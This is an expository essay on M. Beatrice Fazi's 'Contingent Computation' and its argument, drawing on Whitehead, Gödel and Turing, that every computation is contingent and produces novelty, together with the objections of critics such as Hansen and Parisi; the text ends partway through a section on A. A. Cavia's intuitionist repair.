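# M. Beatrice Fazi's "Contingent Computation" and the indeterminacy of computation

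## The book's question and the philosophy behind it

M. Beatrice Fazi's *Contingent Computation* (2018) is a work of philosophy about whether a machine that only follows its program can produce anything new. Fazi argues that every computation does, because running a procedure settles something that was not yet settled. In her view, this indeterminacy belongs to the formal rules themselves, so a computer doesn't need a glitch, random input or an inventive user to produce something new.

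Fazi's question about what is "new" concerns what exists, regardless of what anyone expected. People who ask whether computers are creative usually want to know instead whether the output would surprise or please someone. Fazi (2024), in *Machines That Create*, looks back on the book and writes that novelty lies in a computational process that "does nothing else than what it was supposed to do", which is to bring itself into being.

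Asia Bazdyrieva's podcast *Digital Butterflies* introduces Fazi as Professor in Digital Humanities at the University of Sussex. Fazi first developed the book's argument in a doctoral thesis at Goldsmiths, University of London, *The Aesthetics of Contingent Computation* (2015). The thesis is closed to readers until July 2029, but its abstract already contains the main elements of the book. Parts of the argument also appeared in two journal articles, *Incomputable aesthetics* (*Computational Culture*, 2016) and *Digital aesthetics*, which *Theory, Culture & Society* published online in 2018 and in print in its first issue of 2019. Rowman & Littlefield International published the book in November 2018 and the paperback in August 2020.

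### The case against the digital

Fazi's main opponents are media theorists who draw on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze (1925–1995). Their case starts from the difference between the continuous and the discrete. *Believing in the (Analogico-)Digital* (Buckley, 2011) explains this difference with examples from the communication theorist Anthony Wilden. A thermometer is analogue because its liquid can stand at any height and so follows the temperature continuously. An abacus is digital because each bead counts as being on one side or the other, and how far it slides doesn't matter.

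The philosopher Brian Massumi, in *Parables for the Virtual* (2002, reissued 2021), associates creative change with the analogue rather than the digital. He treats sensation as continuous variation that can cross from one medium into another, as when electricity becomes sound or heat becomes pain. He describes digitisation as a way of arranging alternative states numerically so that a routine can run through them. Buckley quotes his verdict on it: "Step after ploddingly programmed step. Machinic habit."

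An older argument about motion lies behind this. Zeno of Elea reasoned that a flying arrow occupies exactly one place at each moment, so it is at rest at each moment and never moves. Henri Bergson, on whom both Deleuze and Massumi draw heavily, replied that the arrow never *is* at a point of its course. He held that we mark the points on its path afterwards, and that the flight itself is one undivided change. If Bergson is right, a digital record of the flight captures the arrow's positions but not its passage between them. Better engineering can't easily answer this argument, because finer sampling only supplies more positions.

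Deleuze adds the idea of the virtual, which is real without yet being actual. He contrasts it with the merely possible, which is complete in every respect except that it does not exist, and which changes in no other way when it comes to exist. One of his examples of the virtual is the egg. Its chemical gradients are real but do not look like the animal that will grow from them, and growth has to produce a form that did not exist beforehand, even as a picture. People often confuse this concept with the "virtual" of headsets and simulated worlds, which is unrelated. Perotto (2023), in *Is the virtual of virtual technologies the Deleuzian virtual?*, notes that Slavoj Žižek, among others, has warned against oversimplifying Deleuze's concept in debates about virtual technology.

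A digital machine seems confined to predefined possibilities. Before it runs, its designers have fixed which symbols it can hold and which rule takes it from one state to the next. A memory of *n* bits has exactly 2^*n* states, and any computation using that memory follows a path among them. If the program is deterministic, the program and the input together determine that path before the run begins.

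Fazi states the Deleuzian case against the digital as well as its defenders do. On this view, the digital machine "returns, as output, only what one has put in as an input". It iterates and repeats but never differentiates, and so "the digital has no potentiality" (pp. 32–33, quoted at length in Díaz Alva's *Technics and Contingency*, 2023).

Massumi accepts that everything on the Web is preprogrammed, but he still finds that surfing it builds up "analog effects" in the user, as images, sounds and text interfere with one another in thought and sensation. A Deleuzian can therefore accept any amount of novelty around computers without locating any of it in the computers themselves. Buckley complains that this treats the digital as a mere catalyst for the analogue and leaves no way to think about it in its own right.

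Fazi makes a similar complaint about some theorists in the same tradition who have tried to give computation a virtuality by coupling it to the sensing bodies that use it. In the abstract of *Digital aesthetics* she describes the result as a deadlock, because sensation is continuous, digital technology is discrete, and joining them does not turn one into the other. In the book she says more bluntly that such attempts "break down at a conceptual level" when they have to cope with discreteness (p. 31, quoted by Díaz Alva). These theorists have found novelty in what computation is coupled to, and Massumi had already granted that novelty could arise there.

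### Metacomputation

Fazi calls the opposite error metacomputation, the belief "that rational calculation can explain and encompass every element of actuality". Díaz Alva quotes this definition from Fazi's 2016 article and traces the belief from Leibniz's seventeenth-century project of a universal science of calculation to parts of present-day cognitive science and to pancomputationalism, the view that all natural processes are computations.

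Fazi finds a kind of Platonism in the view she calls computational idealism. Plato held that eternal, intelligible forms give the changing world of the senses its shape. Computational idealism gives algorithms the same standing, as "immutable entities, independent from matter as well as from contingency". If algorithms are like that, a wrong result must come from the hardware, the data or the user. Fazi connects this view with popular faith in "a computing machine that can do no wrong", and with the authority that calculating procedures gain in economic and political life when people think they are beyond dispute.

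The label covers people who might not think it describes them. Someone can hold that every physical process is a computation and also that nobody could work out in advance how most of those computations will end. That person is a pancomputationalist who does not believe in infallible machines. Fazi's target combines two ideas, that computation reaches everything and that computation is closed, and she argues against the second.

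A deductive system is closed in the sense that it admits only its axioms and what its rules derive from them. Fazi writes, in another passage that Díaz Alva quotes, that in a computer program, as in an axiomatic system, "everything is closed because everything is inferentially connected". Enthusiasts for metacomputation and critics such as Massumi agree that the system is closed. The enthusiasts welcome this as a guarantee, while the critics take it as the reason nothing new can happen inside a computer.

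Fazi shares the critics' suspicion of metacomputation but denies the premise that both sides accept. Her evidence comes from two results in mathematical logic, Kurt Gödel's of 1931 and Alan Turing's of 1936, which set limits to what formal systems and programs can decide. She looks for novelty in the axioms of computing, rather than in the programs that seem least like logic, such as those that imitate evolution or the brain, because everyone else considers the question settled at the level of axioms.

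### Why a book about logic is about aesthetics

The book's subtitle ends with the words "computational aesthetics". In *Machines That Create*, Fazi explains that she takes aesthetics to be "a study of the generative potential of the real", that is, of how reality comes to contain new things. Art made with computers is at most a small part of that study. She does not mean software that rates photographs, which a computer scientist might expect from the subtitle.

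The Greek *aisthesis* means sensation, and aesthetics was a theory of sensory knowledge before Hegel made it the philosophy of fine art. Fazi calls her approach pre-Hegelian for this reason. She also calls it post-Kantian. Kant asked what conditions any possible experience must meet, and Deleuze asked instead what conditions produce the experience that actually occurs. According to the abstract of her thesis, Fazi adopts Deleuze's question. She drops his answer, which places those conditions in the virtual and so in the indeterminacy of sensation.

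In 2024, Fazi explained why she treats contingency as a matter of aesthetics. She argues that contingency is indeterminacy, and that indeterminacy, as potentiality, brings about the new. Aesthetics investigates how the new comes about, so anyone who looks for computation's own indeterminacy is doing aesthetics.

The first and third steps are largely decisions about words. The second is a substantial claim that comes from metaphysics, not from Gödel or Turing. A question can stay unsettled forever without producing anything, and readers who think of indeterminacy that way will find in Gödel and Turing a proof that formal methods have limits, but no hint of a creative power. To get from limits to creative power, Fazi needs a theory on which becoming definite is how things come to exist, and she takes one from Alfred North Whitehead.

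### Whitehead's events

Whitehead (1861–1947) was an English mathematician who wrote *Principia Mathematica* with Bertrand Russell and turned to metaphysics late in life. His main metaphysical work, *Process and Reality* (1929), describes a world made of events. Its basic unit is the actual occasion, an event that makes itself definite out of what it takes in. Things that last, such as stones and people, are groups of occasions that succeed one another in a pattern.

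Suppose a cook has salted a soup once and now tastes it. An actual occasion is far smaller and briefer than this, and a cook tasting soup would comprise an enormous number of them, but the larger example makes the parts easier to see. The tasting takes in things that have already happened: the soup as it has turned out, the heat of the spoon, the mouthful before. Whitehead calls this taking in "prehension", and when an occasion takes in earlier events, the prehension is physical. The tasting also takes in saltiness, which is an eternal object, Whitehead's term for a pure possibility that can enter many events. Saltiness occurs in tears and sea water as well as in soup, and one can think of it without thinking of any of these. Taking in an eternal object is a conceptual prehension. Colours are also eternal objects, and so are numbers, which matters a good deal for Fazi's project.

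At the start, how all this will combine is undetermined. By the end, the tasting has become one definite taste, hot and still a little flat. Whitehead calls this "a process of transition from indetermination towards terminal determination" (quoted by Díaz Alva). The occasion then ends and joins the settled past, and the next event, in which the cook reaches for the salt, takes it in physically.

The kitchen example also illustrates two kinds of potentiality. Saltiness considered apart from any particular pot is pure potentiality, because nothing about it determines whether or where it will occur. Real potentiality is what the current state of the world leaves possible. This soup can become saltier, but because someone has already salted it, it can't become a soup that was never salted.

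Whitehead says that occasions "feel" and "experience" what they take in, and he applies these words to electrons as well as people. Fazi calls this doctrine panexperientialism and keeps a minimal version of it. She equates experience with an actual thing's process of determining itself (pp. 13–14 of the book, quoted by Díaz Alva). So when she writes of computation's own experience, she means this process, not awareness or sensation.

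Two features of this scheme explain why Fazi turns from Deleuze to Whitehead. The more important is that Whitehead's units of becoming are discrete. Like Bergson, Whitehead considered Zeno's paradoxes, but he drew a different conclusion. He argued that if every act of becoming consisted of earlier and later acts, without end, there would be no first act and nothing could begin, so each act must occur whole. Bergson saw the arrow's entire flight as one indivisible change, whereas Whitehead saw it as a succession of indivisible changes that together make up continuity. Fazi calls this "the becoming of discreteness", a phrase from page 76 that Díaz Alva singles out. The fact that a computer works in separate steps therefore does not rule out becoming in computation.

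The other feature is conceptual prehension. Deleuze's virtual belongs to sensation, so a procedure that senses nothing cannot take part in it. Whitehead's occasions also relate to pure possibilities, which he calls eternal objects and which belong to what can be thought. Steven Shaviro, another reader of both philosophers, treats eternal objects as much the same thing as the virtual, and Díaz Alva reports that Fazi objects because of this difference between sensation and thought. She also doesn't want to treat eternal objects as Platonic forms, because that would let computational idealism back in. Eternal objects are not rules that occasions must follow, and nobody can know them apart from the occasions they enter. The book describes them as "the indeterminacy that determines the realisation of the actual occasion" (p. 134).

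Fazi then treats computational processes as actual occasions. In *Explorations in the Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021), an interview with David Beer, she attributes both kinds of prehension to them. They manipulate data physically and deal logically with their own indeterminacy.

It is unclear how well Whitehead's philosophy fits computation. A bit is discrete because engineers have agreed to read one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, while Whitehead's occasions are supposed to be discrete regardless of any convention. Every occasion in his system also adds something new to the world, including those that make up a stone, so computations, if they are occasions, produce novelty in the same sense that a stone does. To say something about computation in particular, Fazi has to find a pure possibility that enters a formal procedure because the procedure is formal. Her candidate is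 the infinity she reads in Turing's account of what no algorithm can compute.

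## What Gödel and Turing proved, and what Fazi infers

### Gödel's theorem

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, applies to any set of axioms that meets three conditions. The axioms must be consistent, meaning that nobody can derive both a sentence and its negation from them. A mechanical procedure must be able to list them, even if the list never ends. They must also contain enough arithmetic, which roughly means the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. If the axioms meet these conditions, some sentence of arithmetic can be neither proved nor refuted from them.

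A formal axiomatic system that does not meet these conditions can be complete. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the arithmetic of addition alone is complete, meaning that its axioms settle every sentence in its language.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, usually called G, that is true exactly when the axioms do not prove it. If they did prove it, they would also prove that this proof exists, because checking a proof is mechanical, and that would contradict G. Consistent axioms therefore don't prove G, so G is true. To show that they don't refute G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser constructed a more elaborate sentence for which consistency is enough.

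Adding G as a new axiom does not make the system complete. The enlarged system is still consistent and listable and still contains arithmetic, so the theorem applies again and yields a new unprovable sentence, this time about proofs from the longer list of axioms. A program could keep adding such sentences forever, but the resulting set of axioms would still be mechanically listable, and so still incomplete. Taking every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would give completeness, but no procedure can list those truths.

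### Turing's machines

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked whether a mechanical method could tell, for any formula of basic logic, whether it is provable. He noted that this differs from Gödel's question of whether every formula is either provable or refutable. If every formula were, a machine could decide whether a given formula is provable by listing all the proofs until the formula or its negation turned up. Gödel had ruled out this method for systems like his, but another method might still have separated the provable formulas from the rest.

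To settle the matter, Turing had to define a mechanical method exactly. He described a machine that has a finite number of internal conditions and scans a paper tape one square at a time. Its condition and the symbol on the scanned square determine whether it prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition comes next. Turing's first example has four conditions and starts on a blank tape. It prints 0, moves two squares right, prints 1, moves two squares right and begins again, so it produces 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. He also designed a universal machine, which can do the work of any other such machine when given that machine's instructions on its tape.

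Turing calls these automatic machines, because the current configuration completely determines each move. He contrasts them with choice machines, which sometimes reach an ambiguous configuration and stop until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice. He then sets choice machines aside, so his results about the limits of computation concern machines whose every step is determined. Allowing choices would not remove those limits. In a footnote, Turing replaces a choice machine that searches for proofs with an automatic one that tries every possible sequence of choices in order.

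### The halting argument

Textbooks usually credit Turing with proving that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" doesn't occur in his paper. His machines compute the digits of real numbers, so a successful machine goes on printing digits forever. Turing calls such a machine circle-free, and one that prints only finitely many digits circular. He proved that no machine can identify all the circle-free ones, and that no machine can determine in every case whether another will ever print a 0. The second problem is equivalent to the halting problem, for which Stephen Kleene gave the now familiar argument in 1952.

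The argument starts from the assumption that there is a program H that correctly reports, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. We can use H to build another program, Q. Given the text of a program P, Q uses H to check whether P would halt with its own text as input. If H reports that P would halt, Q enters an endless loop. If H reports that P would run forever, Q halts.

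Q can be run on its own text. If Q halts, H must have reported that it would not, and if Q runs forever, H must have reported that it would halt. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

The proof rules out a single method for all cases, though individual cases are often easy. Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, and Hamkins and Nenu note that a loop that repeats exactly is also recognisable. The difficulty comes from programs that keep running without repeating.

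Turing's result gives another route to incompleteness. If a program prints a 0, the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that it does, because the proof only has to record the finite run up to that point. Suppose the axioms also proved, of every program that never prints a 0, that it never does. A machine could then solve the printing problem by searching through the proofs, but Turing showed that no machine can solve it. So some program never prints a 0 although the axioms cannot prove that it never does.

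### What Fazi takes from the theorems

Fazi concludes that formal systems are open-ended. She writes that "incompleteness means that more axioms can be added to the formal system", and she takes incomputability to mean that further digits and steps can always be added to a calculation (p. 119, which Díaz Alva quotes). In her account, Turing's machine works by dividing the infinite into finite parts, so computation consists of quantities that "cannot be fully counted" (p. 124). She writes that a program that follows its rule is contingent "thanks to the infinity that is inscribed in its being preprogrammed" (p. 130).

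Fazi takes the theorems to show that mathematical reasoning exceeds any finite formulation of it, not that reason has failed or that relativism is justified. This is a sound argument against the metacomputational hope of settling every question by calculation, since calculation cannot settle every question even in arithmetic.

A passage in Turing's paper suits Fazi's argument even better than the theorems do. Turing defines a sequence whose *n*th digit is 1 if *n* is the number of a circle-free machine and 0 otherwise. No machine can compute the whole sequence. Turing allows that any given number of its digits might still be calculable, but after enough of them "an essentially new method is necessary". Novelty is therefore required within a formal subject, but whoever wants the next digits has to find the new method, and no machine already running supplies it.

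Fazi prefers Turing to Gödel because of the role each gives the human mind. Gödel was a Platonist who thought mathematicians could use rational intuition to grasp truths that their formal systems couldn't prove. Fazi objects that this makes the openness of formal systems depend on a human subject with special insight. She argues that Turing instead finds the limit in the automated procedure itself.

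Turing's paper partly supports Fazi. Turing begins with a person calculating on paper, whose "state of mind" helps determine each step. He then supposes that after every step this person stops, writes a note of instructions for resuming, and forgets everything. The note replaces the state of mind, and the calculation continues as before. The incompleteness theorem doesn't need intuition either, since a machine can check a formal proof that, if the axioms are consistent, G is unprovable.

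### Three computations

Fazi's claim covers every computation. She writes that computational operations "confront indeterminacy in each and every iterative process" (p. 130, again quoted from Díaz Alva), so the claim should hold even for a simple sum.

A Turing machine can add 2 and 3 using a tape that holds two strokes, a blank square and three more strokes. It starts at the leftmost stroke, moves right to the blank, fills it with a stroke, continues past the last stroke, then steps back and erases that one. After eight moves, five strokes remain and the machine halts. A longer program could compute the same sum, but it would be a different computation. The halting theorem doesn't make this outcome uncertain, because the theorem concerns a test for all programs, and we already know what this one does.

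A short program can produce every digit of the square root of 2, although this number seems to suit Fazi's argument better because its digits never end. At each decimal place, the program tries the digits from 0 to 9 and keeps the largest one for which the square of the result stays below 2, which gives 1.4, then 1.41, then 1.414. Turing proved that π, *e* and all real algebraic numbers, including the square root of 2, are computable.

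*Warren Sack reviews The Digital and Its Discontents* (Sack, 2025) discusses a book by Aden Evens, who argues that digital logic leaves no place for contingency. Sack recalls that Leibniz compared necessary truths to rational numbers and contingent truths to irrational ones, because a finite analysis never fully resolves a contingent truth or an irrational number. He asks whether it matters to Evens's case that a program that never terminates can represent an irrational number. Such a program shows that a finite rule can define something inexhaustible, but not that the result is contingent in the ordinary sense, because no digit of the square root of 2 could have been different.

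The same example is a problem for Fazi's argument. "More digits and steps can be added" accurately describes calculating the square root of 2, which is computable. In Turing's paper, a working machine is one that never stops producing output. Díaz Alva explains Fazi's infinity as an endless sequence of finite steps that no real, time-bound device can compute in full. By that standard, the square root of 2 would be incomputable too. In Turing's sense, however, a number is incomputable when no single program can generate its digits, even with unlimited time.

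The busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, are incomputable in this sense. The *n*th number is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with *n* internal states and two symbols takes before halting, if it starts on a blank tape and does eventually halt. The first five are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and an online collaboration proved the fifth in 2024. A program that gave the number for every *n* would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, because a machine that hasn't stopped after that many steps never will. No such program can exist, since the halting problem for blank tapes is as unsolvable as the general problem.

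Each of these numbers is nevertheless definite, and a program that prints it computes it, but no program can compute the complete list. Any axioms that meet Gödel's conditions also can't prove the value for machines beyond some size, so mathematicians would need new axioms to go further. This case fits Fazi's reading better than the other two do. On the usual view of mathematics, though, the new axioms would only let people prove a value that was already fixed. Someone who thinks mathematical facts begin to exist when people prove them could call the value unsettled. But even they would have no reason to call the sum of 2 and 3 unsettled, because there is a method for computing it that is sure to finish.

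### Six words that are easy to confuse

| Term | What it describes | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomputable | A number, function or problem | No single algorithm gives every digit, value or answer | The busy beaver numbers, taken together |
| Undecidable | A yes-or-no problem, or a sentence relative to some axioms | No algorithm answers every case, or the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence | The halting problem; Gödel's G |
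| Random, in the algorithmic sense | An infinite sequence of digits | No program much shorter than an opening stretch of the sequence can produce that stretch | Almost any endless series of coin tosses, but not the digits of √2 |
| Unpredictable | A process, for a particular observer | The observer can't tell the outcome beforehand | The five-condition record holder, before anyone ran it |
| Nondeterministic | A machine | Its present configuration allows more than one next move | Turing's choice machines |
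| Contingent, in Fazi's sense | A rule-bound procedure | Something within it is unsettled and becomes settled as it runs | Every computation, if she is right |

The five-condition record holder shows how much these notions can differ. Its rules determine each of its 47,176,870 steps, and its running time is a computable number, but nobody could have guessed that number from its short table of instructions. Running the machine removed this unpredictability without changing the machine.

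Fazi tries to infer the last row of the table from the first two. Incomputability and undecidability in Turing's sense are properties of infinite families of cases, and Gödel's incompleteness is a property of systems of axioms. Fazi's contingency is supposed to be a property of each procedure, including those that finish in eight moves, but this doesn't follow from the theorems.

### What a philosophical reading can keep

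Fazi has an answer to this. She says in *Incomputable aesthetics* that she will use the two results philosophically, "beyond the technical scope of Gödel's and Turing's work", and in the abstract of *Digital aesthetics* she likewise proposes to reconsider incomputability as a philosopher. She is asking what kind of thing a formal system must be if these theorems are true of it, and a counterexample from a single sum doesn't settle that question.

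No programming language in which every program is sure to halt can express every computable function that has a value for all inputs. A fully general language must therefore also allow programs that never finish, and no algorithm can separate all of those programs from the rest. This limit comes from making formal rules general, not from bad engineering or an untidy world. It gives Fazi good grounds to reject the picture of computation as a closed system in which a rule settles every question.

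If Fazi uses the theorems beyond their technical scope, they no longer prove that any particular computation contains indeterminacy. A reader can accept Gödel's and Turing's proofs and still hold that the program and its input determined the sum before anyone ran the program. The word "incomputable" also becomes harder to define. In *The Contingency of Process*, Hansen (2025) draws on the mathematician Giuseppe Longo to root the incomputable in the aspects of sensation that computation can't measure, which is close to the opposite of Fazi's purely formal source. Turing's proof doesn't show which account is right, so Fazi has to argue from Whitehead's metaphysics, in particular by giving the incomputable the role of his eternal objects.

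### Parisi, Chaitin and Omega

The digital theorist Luciana Parisi has tried to find the incomputable inside every program by another route. She and Fazi set it out in their chapter *Do Algorithms Have Fun?*, in *Fun and Software* (2014), where "fun" is the satisfaction, in Whitehead's sense, of a procedure that completes its task. They compare algorithms to actual occasions, but object that an occasion is dynamic, while a Turing machine only carries out preset steps. They reply that algorithms relate to the incomputable as occasions relate to eternal objects. They also recognise that in Turing's work the incomputable looks like an outer limit, where computation stops. To place it inside computation, they turn to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, whom they read as showing that "all tasks have a margin of incomputability".

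Parisi (2015), in *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable*, makes the stronger claim that randomness is the "absolute condition" of computation. She bases this on Chaitin's number Omega and on the idea that every computation's output is greater than its input.

Omega is the probability that a universal computer will halt if coin tosses supply its program. The definition requires a computer on which no complete program is the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where a program ends. A particular program of *k* bits then comes up with probability 1/2^*k*, and Omega is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs that halt:

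Ω = Σ 2^(−|*p*|), for every halting program *p*, where |*p*| is its length in bits.

If the only halting programs were 0, 10 and 110, the sum would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8, or 0.875. A universal computer has infinitely many halting programs, and the value of Omega depends on which computer one chooses.

Suppose someone knew the first *n* bits of Omega. They could run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add up the probabilities of those that halt until the total reached the value of those *n* bits. Any program of at most *n* bits that was still running would never halt, because its probability would push the total above Omega. Knowing all the bits of Omega would therefore solve the halting problem, so no program can compute them all. The bits are also algorithmically random, since a program that prints the first *n* of them must be at least about *n* bits long.

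Omega sums up the halting behaviour of all the programs on a machine, so its randomness doesn't imply that every program contains randomness. The program that adds 2 and 3, for example, contributes one term to the sum because it halts, but it contains no random digits. Omega is also deterministic, since the choice of computer fixes all its bits.

The claim about output and input is also false. A program can erase its input and leave nothing. Even an output longer than the input, such as a million digits of the square root of 2, can contain little information in Chaitin's sense, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The program and its input together completely describe the output, so the output can't contain much more information than they do. Parisi also says Omega's name refers to the probability that "this number is infinite", but Omega is a finite number between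 0 and 1, and the probability is that of a program halting.

Fazi's argument from Turing doesn't depend on these claims, since she holds that a preset rule is contingent even without random data. But in their chapter, she and Parisi tried to find something incomputable in each individual run. Her argument still needs this, and Omega does not supply it.

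## The argument that computation is contingent, and its critics

No theorem shows that the incomputable is present in each run of a program, so Fazi's argument depends on what she means by contingency and how well Whitehead's account of events fits computers.

### What Fazi means by contingency

Philosophers usually call something contingent if it could have been otherwise. In this sense it is contingent that a tossed coin landed heads, but not that 2 and 3 make 5. Fazi uses the word differently. On pages 129 and 130 of the book, in a passage Díaz Alva quotes at length, she defines contingency as "the ontological status of algorithmic operations of ordering and systematising the real" by logical and quantitative means. Contingency in this sense belongs to the operations themselves, regardless of what anyone knows about them. She adds that a preset rule "does not in fact have to be other than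 itself" to be contingent. A program that adds 2 and 3 is therefore contingent for Fazi, even though it could never have produced 6.

In 2024 Fazi distinguished contingency from randomness, unpredictability, unknowability, chaos, irrationality, chance, accidents, errors and glitches. Using a random number generator or running on a failing memory chip doesn't make a program contingent in her sense. She also excludes whatever a program takes from its surroundings. In the interview with Beer she proposes to "divorce the concept of the contingent from that of the empirical".

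A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, alters some of them at random and carries the best into the next round. It gets its variety by imitating biological evolution, an approach Fazi calls "computational empiricism". She objects that this approach assumes contingency can come only from the world of the senses. If she is right, the loop that compares the candidates is contingent even without the random changes.

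Díaz Alva calls Fazi's position the internality thesis because it places contingency within computation. According to the opposing externality thesis, contingency comes to computers only from the people, materials and institutions around them. He gives the philosopher Yuk Hui as one example of this second view. Hui equates the contingent with the improbable and argues that machine learning tames it by reducing it to what is most likely. Díaz Alva thinks theories of the glitch also tend towards the externality thesis, because a glitch counts as contingent only if it departs from somebody's plan, even when the fault lies inside the machine.

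Fazi accepts the distinction and her place in it. She connects the externality thesis with the view that technology is a prosthesis, an extension of human abilities, and she thinks computing may be too unlike us to be one. So she can't answer her critics by saying that computers become contingent once people use them.

### The argument in five steps

Fazi's reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

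1. Something new arises when something indeterminate becomes determinate.
2. Every actual occasion, Whitehead's basic event, determines itself in this way.
3. A computational process is an actual occasion.
4. The indeterminacy that a computational process takes in is formal, and the incomputable has the role that Whitehead gives to eternal objects, his pure possibilities.
5. Computation therefore produces novelty by doing exactly what its program prescribes.

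Fazi states most of this directly. In her interview with Beer she says that "ontological indeterminacy is what brings about the new", and she describes computations as "discrete processes of self-determination". In *Contingent Computation* she writes that a "residue of infinity" enters computation (p. 134).

The first three premises are enough to show that computation produces something new, but the premise about the incomputable is needed to explain where the novelty comes from. Without it, computers would produce novelty only in the way that ordinary objects such as kettles do.

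### Not yet happened, or not yet fixed

The word "indeterminate" in the first premise can mean either that an outcome has not yet appeared or that nothing yet fixes what it will be. When a machine adds 2 and 3, the sum is indeterminate only in the first sense. Before the machine runs, the five strokes that represent the sum are not on the tape, but the program and the input allow no other outcome.

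Massumi and the other critics of the digital claimed that a program fixes everything that happens when it runs. They never denied that its steps have yet to happen when it starts. If Fazi's first premise covers cases like the film, it applies to every computation, but the critics can accept her conclusion without changing their minds. If it covers only cases like the coin, it doesn't apply to deterministic programs.

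Fazi asks her readers to think of computation "as a process of determination (and not as a matrix of total determinism)" (p. 132, quoted by Díaz Alva). This is partly right, because running a program is an event distinct from the program's text. That distinction is a good reason to treat computations as real events with their own histories, but it is not a good reason to think that the program left the outcome open.

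### Whether the conclusion is too general

For Whitehead, every occasion is new, even in a stone, so running the addition program a million times produces a million new events, all ending in five strokes. Fazi can accept this because her question about the new is about what exists. But a follower of Deleuze would call a million identical runs repetition without differentiation, which was the original complaint against the digital.

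Fazi answers that computing has its own logical source of indeterminacy, the incomputable. A stone has no program for the incomputable to enter. The argument therefore has to rely on the fourth premise alone to distinguish computers from other things.

It also creates a difficulty about those million runs. The incomputable is the same for all of them, since Turing's theorem doesn't change from run to run. Whitehead can say that no two occasions are alike, because each inherits a different past. The second run's past includes the first run, and it starts later, on a slightly warmer processor. But these differences enter through physical prehension, an occasion's taking in of earlier events. Only the physical side of the process therefore distinguishes the runs, and Fazi wanted to find contingency without relying on that side.

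### Whether contingency can be purely formal

Mark Hansen, a media theorist at Duke University, begins from the physical side. His book *Feed-Forward* (2015) is about sensors, data mining and other media that work too fast for people to perceive. He uses Whitehead to argue that these media add to what he calls "worldly sensibility", the world's capacity to be felt and to affect what comes next.

Fazi reviewed that book for the journal *Radical Philosophy* in *Black-boxed* (2016). Díaz Alva quotes her judgement that Hansen had written "a Whiteheadian phenomenology of contemporary media situations", meaning a study of how people experience technology rather than of what the technology is. She also criticised him for not engaging more directly with the calculations such media perform, which are the starting point of her own book, published two years later.

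Hansen (2024), in *The Contingency of Process, or Why There Is No Computation-in-itself*, objects that Fazi has separated calculation from everything else that happens when a computer runs. His main evidence is Whitehead's rule that every occasion has a physical pole and a mental one: "No actual entity is devoid of either pole". Whitehead also holds that an occasion's conceptual side derives from its physical side, and Hansen quotes his remark, "You cannot know what is red by merely thinking of redness."

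Fazi agrees that computations have both sides, but she disagrees with Hansen about whether the formal side can have its own contingency. Hansen points out that if a computation's axioms make it contingent, it is contingent before anyone runs it. He thinks this makes no sense, because he uses "contingency" to mean what results when a particular event settles something. Fazi could reply that the indeterminacy belongs to the rules and the novelty to the run, but she would then have to stop equating contingency with indeterminacy, which she was still doing in 2024.

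Hansen also denies that pure potentiality exists. He accepts only real potentiality, the possibility left open by the world as it stands, and says it consists of what could have happened a moment ago but didn't. The possible next steps of a computation depend on its data, its hardware and the electricity that powers it. Other things therefore determine a computation before it determines itself, whereas Fazi equates a computation's experience with self-determination alone.

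This rests on Hansen's larger revision of Whitehead. He argues that finished occasions bring new ones into existence, and that each new occasion matters chiefly for what it adds to the settled world. Most readers instead locate creativity in the occasion that is still forming, and treat finished occasions as material for it to use.

Hansen concludes that Fazi risks what Whitehead called the fallacy of misplaced concreteness, which is to mistake an abstraction for the thing it was abstracted from, as if the contour lines on a map were physical features of the land. He objects to treating the formal side of computation as an act that computers perform apart from their physical operation, not to studying it. The charge is awkward for Fazi because she accuses metacomputation of idealising algorithms in much the same way.

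This case comes only partly from Whitehead. The rule about the two poles is his, but Hansen rejects Whitehead's pure potentiality and eternal objects as a remnant of Platonism. Fazi can accept the rule without accepting Hansen's revision, since every occasion may need a physical side without that side being the source of everything new in it.

Whitehead's own text raises another problem for Fazi. He says that when an occasion takes in an earlier event physically, it also takes in conceptually the eternal object which that event exemplifies. Tasting a salty soup, for example, brings in saltiness. By the same rule, a machine that scans two strokes and then three might take in the numbers 2 and 3. It is hard to see how it takes in the incomputable, because a program can produce any finite string of symbols, so nothing on the tape exemplifies incomputability. Whitehead does let occasions take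 in related possibilities beyond what they inherit, and Fazi could appeal to this, but she would still have to explain why a machine adding 2 and 3 takes in the incomputable.

Another problem is the size of Whitehead's occasions. They are tiny, and Hansen treats a computation of any length as a "society", a group of many atomic computations. If the occasion is a single step, such as reading a stroke and moving right, it is too small for incomputability, which concerns what programs do over unlimited time. If the occasion is the whole run, a program that never halts is an occasion that never finishes, but Whitehead says every occasion ends in full determination. Programs that never halt make the halting problem unsolvable, so Fazi can hardly leave them out.

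Hansen follows Longo in treating the incomputable as whatever measurement misses, and this view has a weakness too. Longo emphasises Turing's late work on how patterns form in living things. Every physical measurement is approximate, and fluctuations too small to measure can grow until they change the outcome. This seriously limits a computer model of the weather or an embryo. But adding strokes on a tape involves no such measurement, and engineers design digital circuits to keep small voltage fluctuations from turning a 0 into a 1, so the sum comes out the same even though the electrical event differs a little each time.

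### Whether time supplies the indeterminacy

A. A. Cavia, a computer scientist and philosopher, has proposed a repair that keeps the logic and adds time. He uses intuitionism, a school of mathematics that holds that a statement is true only once someone has a construction that proves it. If a program has run for a year without printing a 0, most mathematicians would say that either it will print one some day or it never will, even if nobody can find out which. An intuitionist won't assert this without a method for deciding the question.

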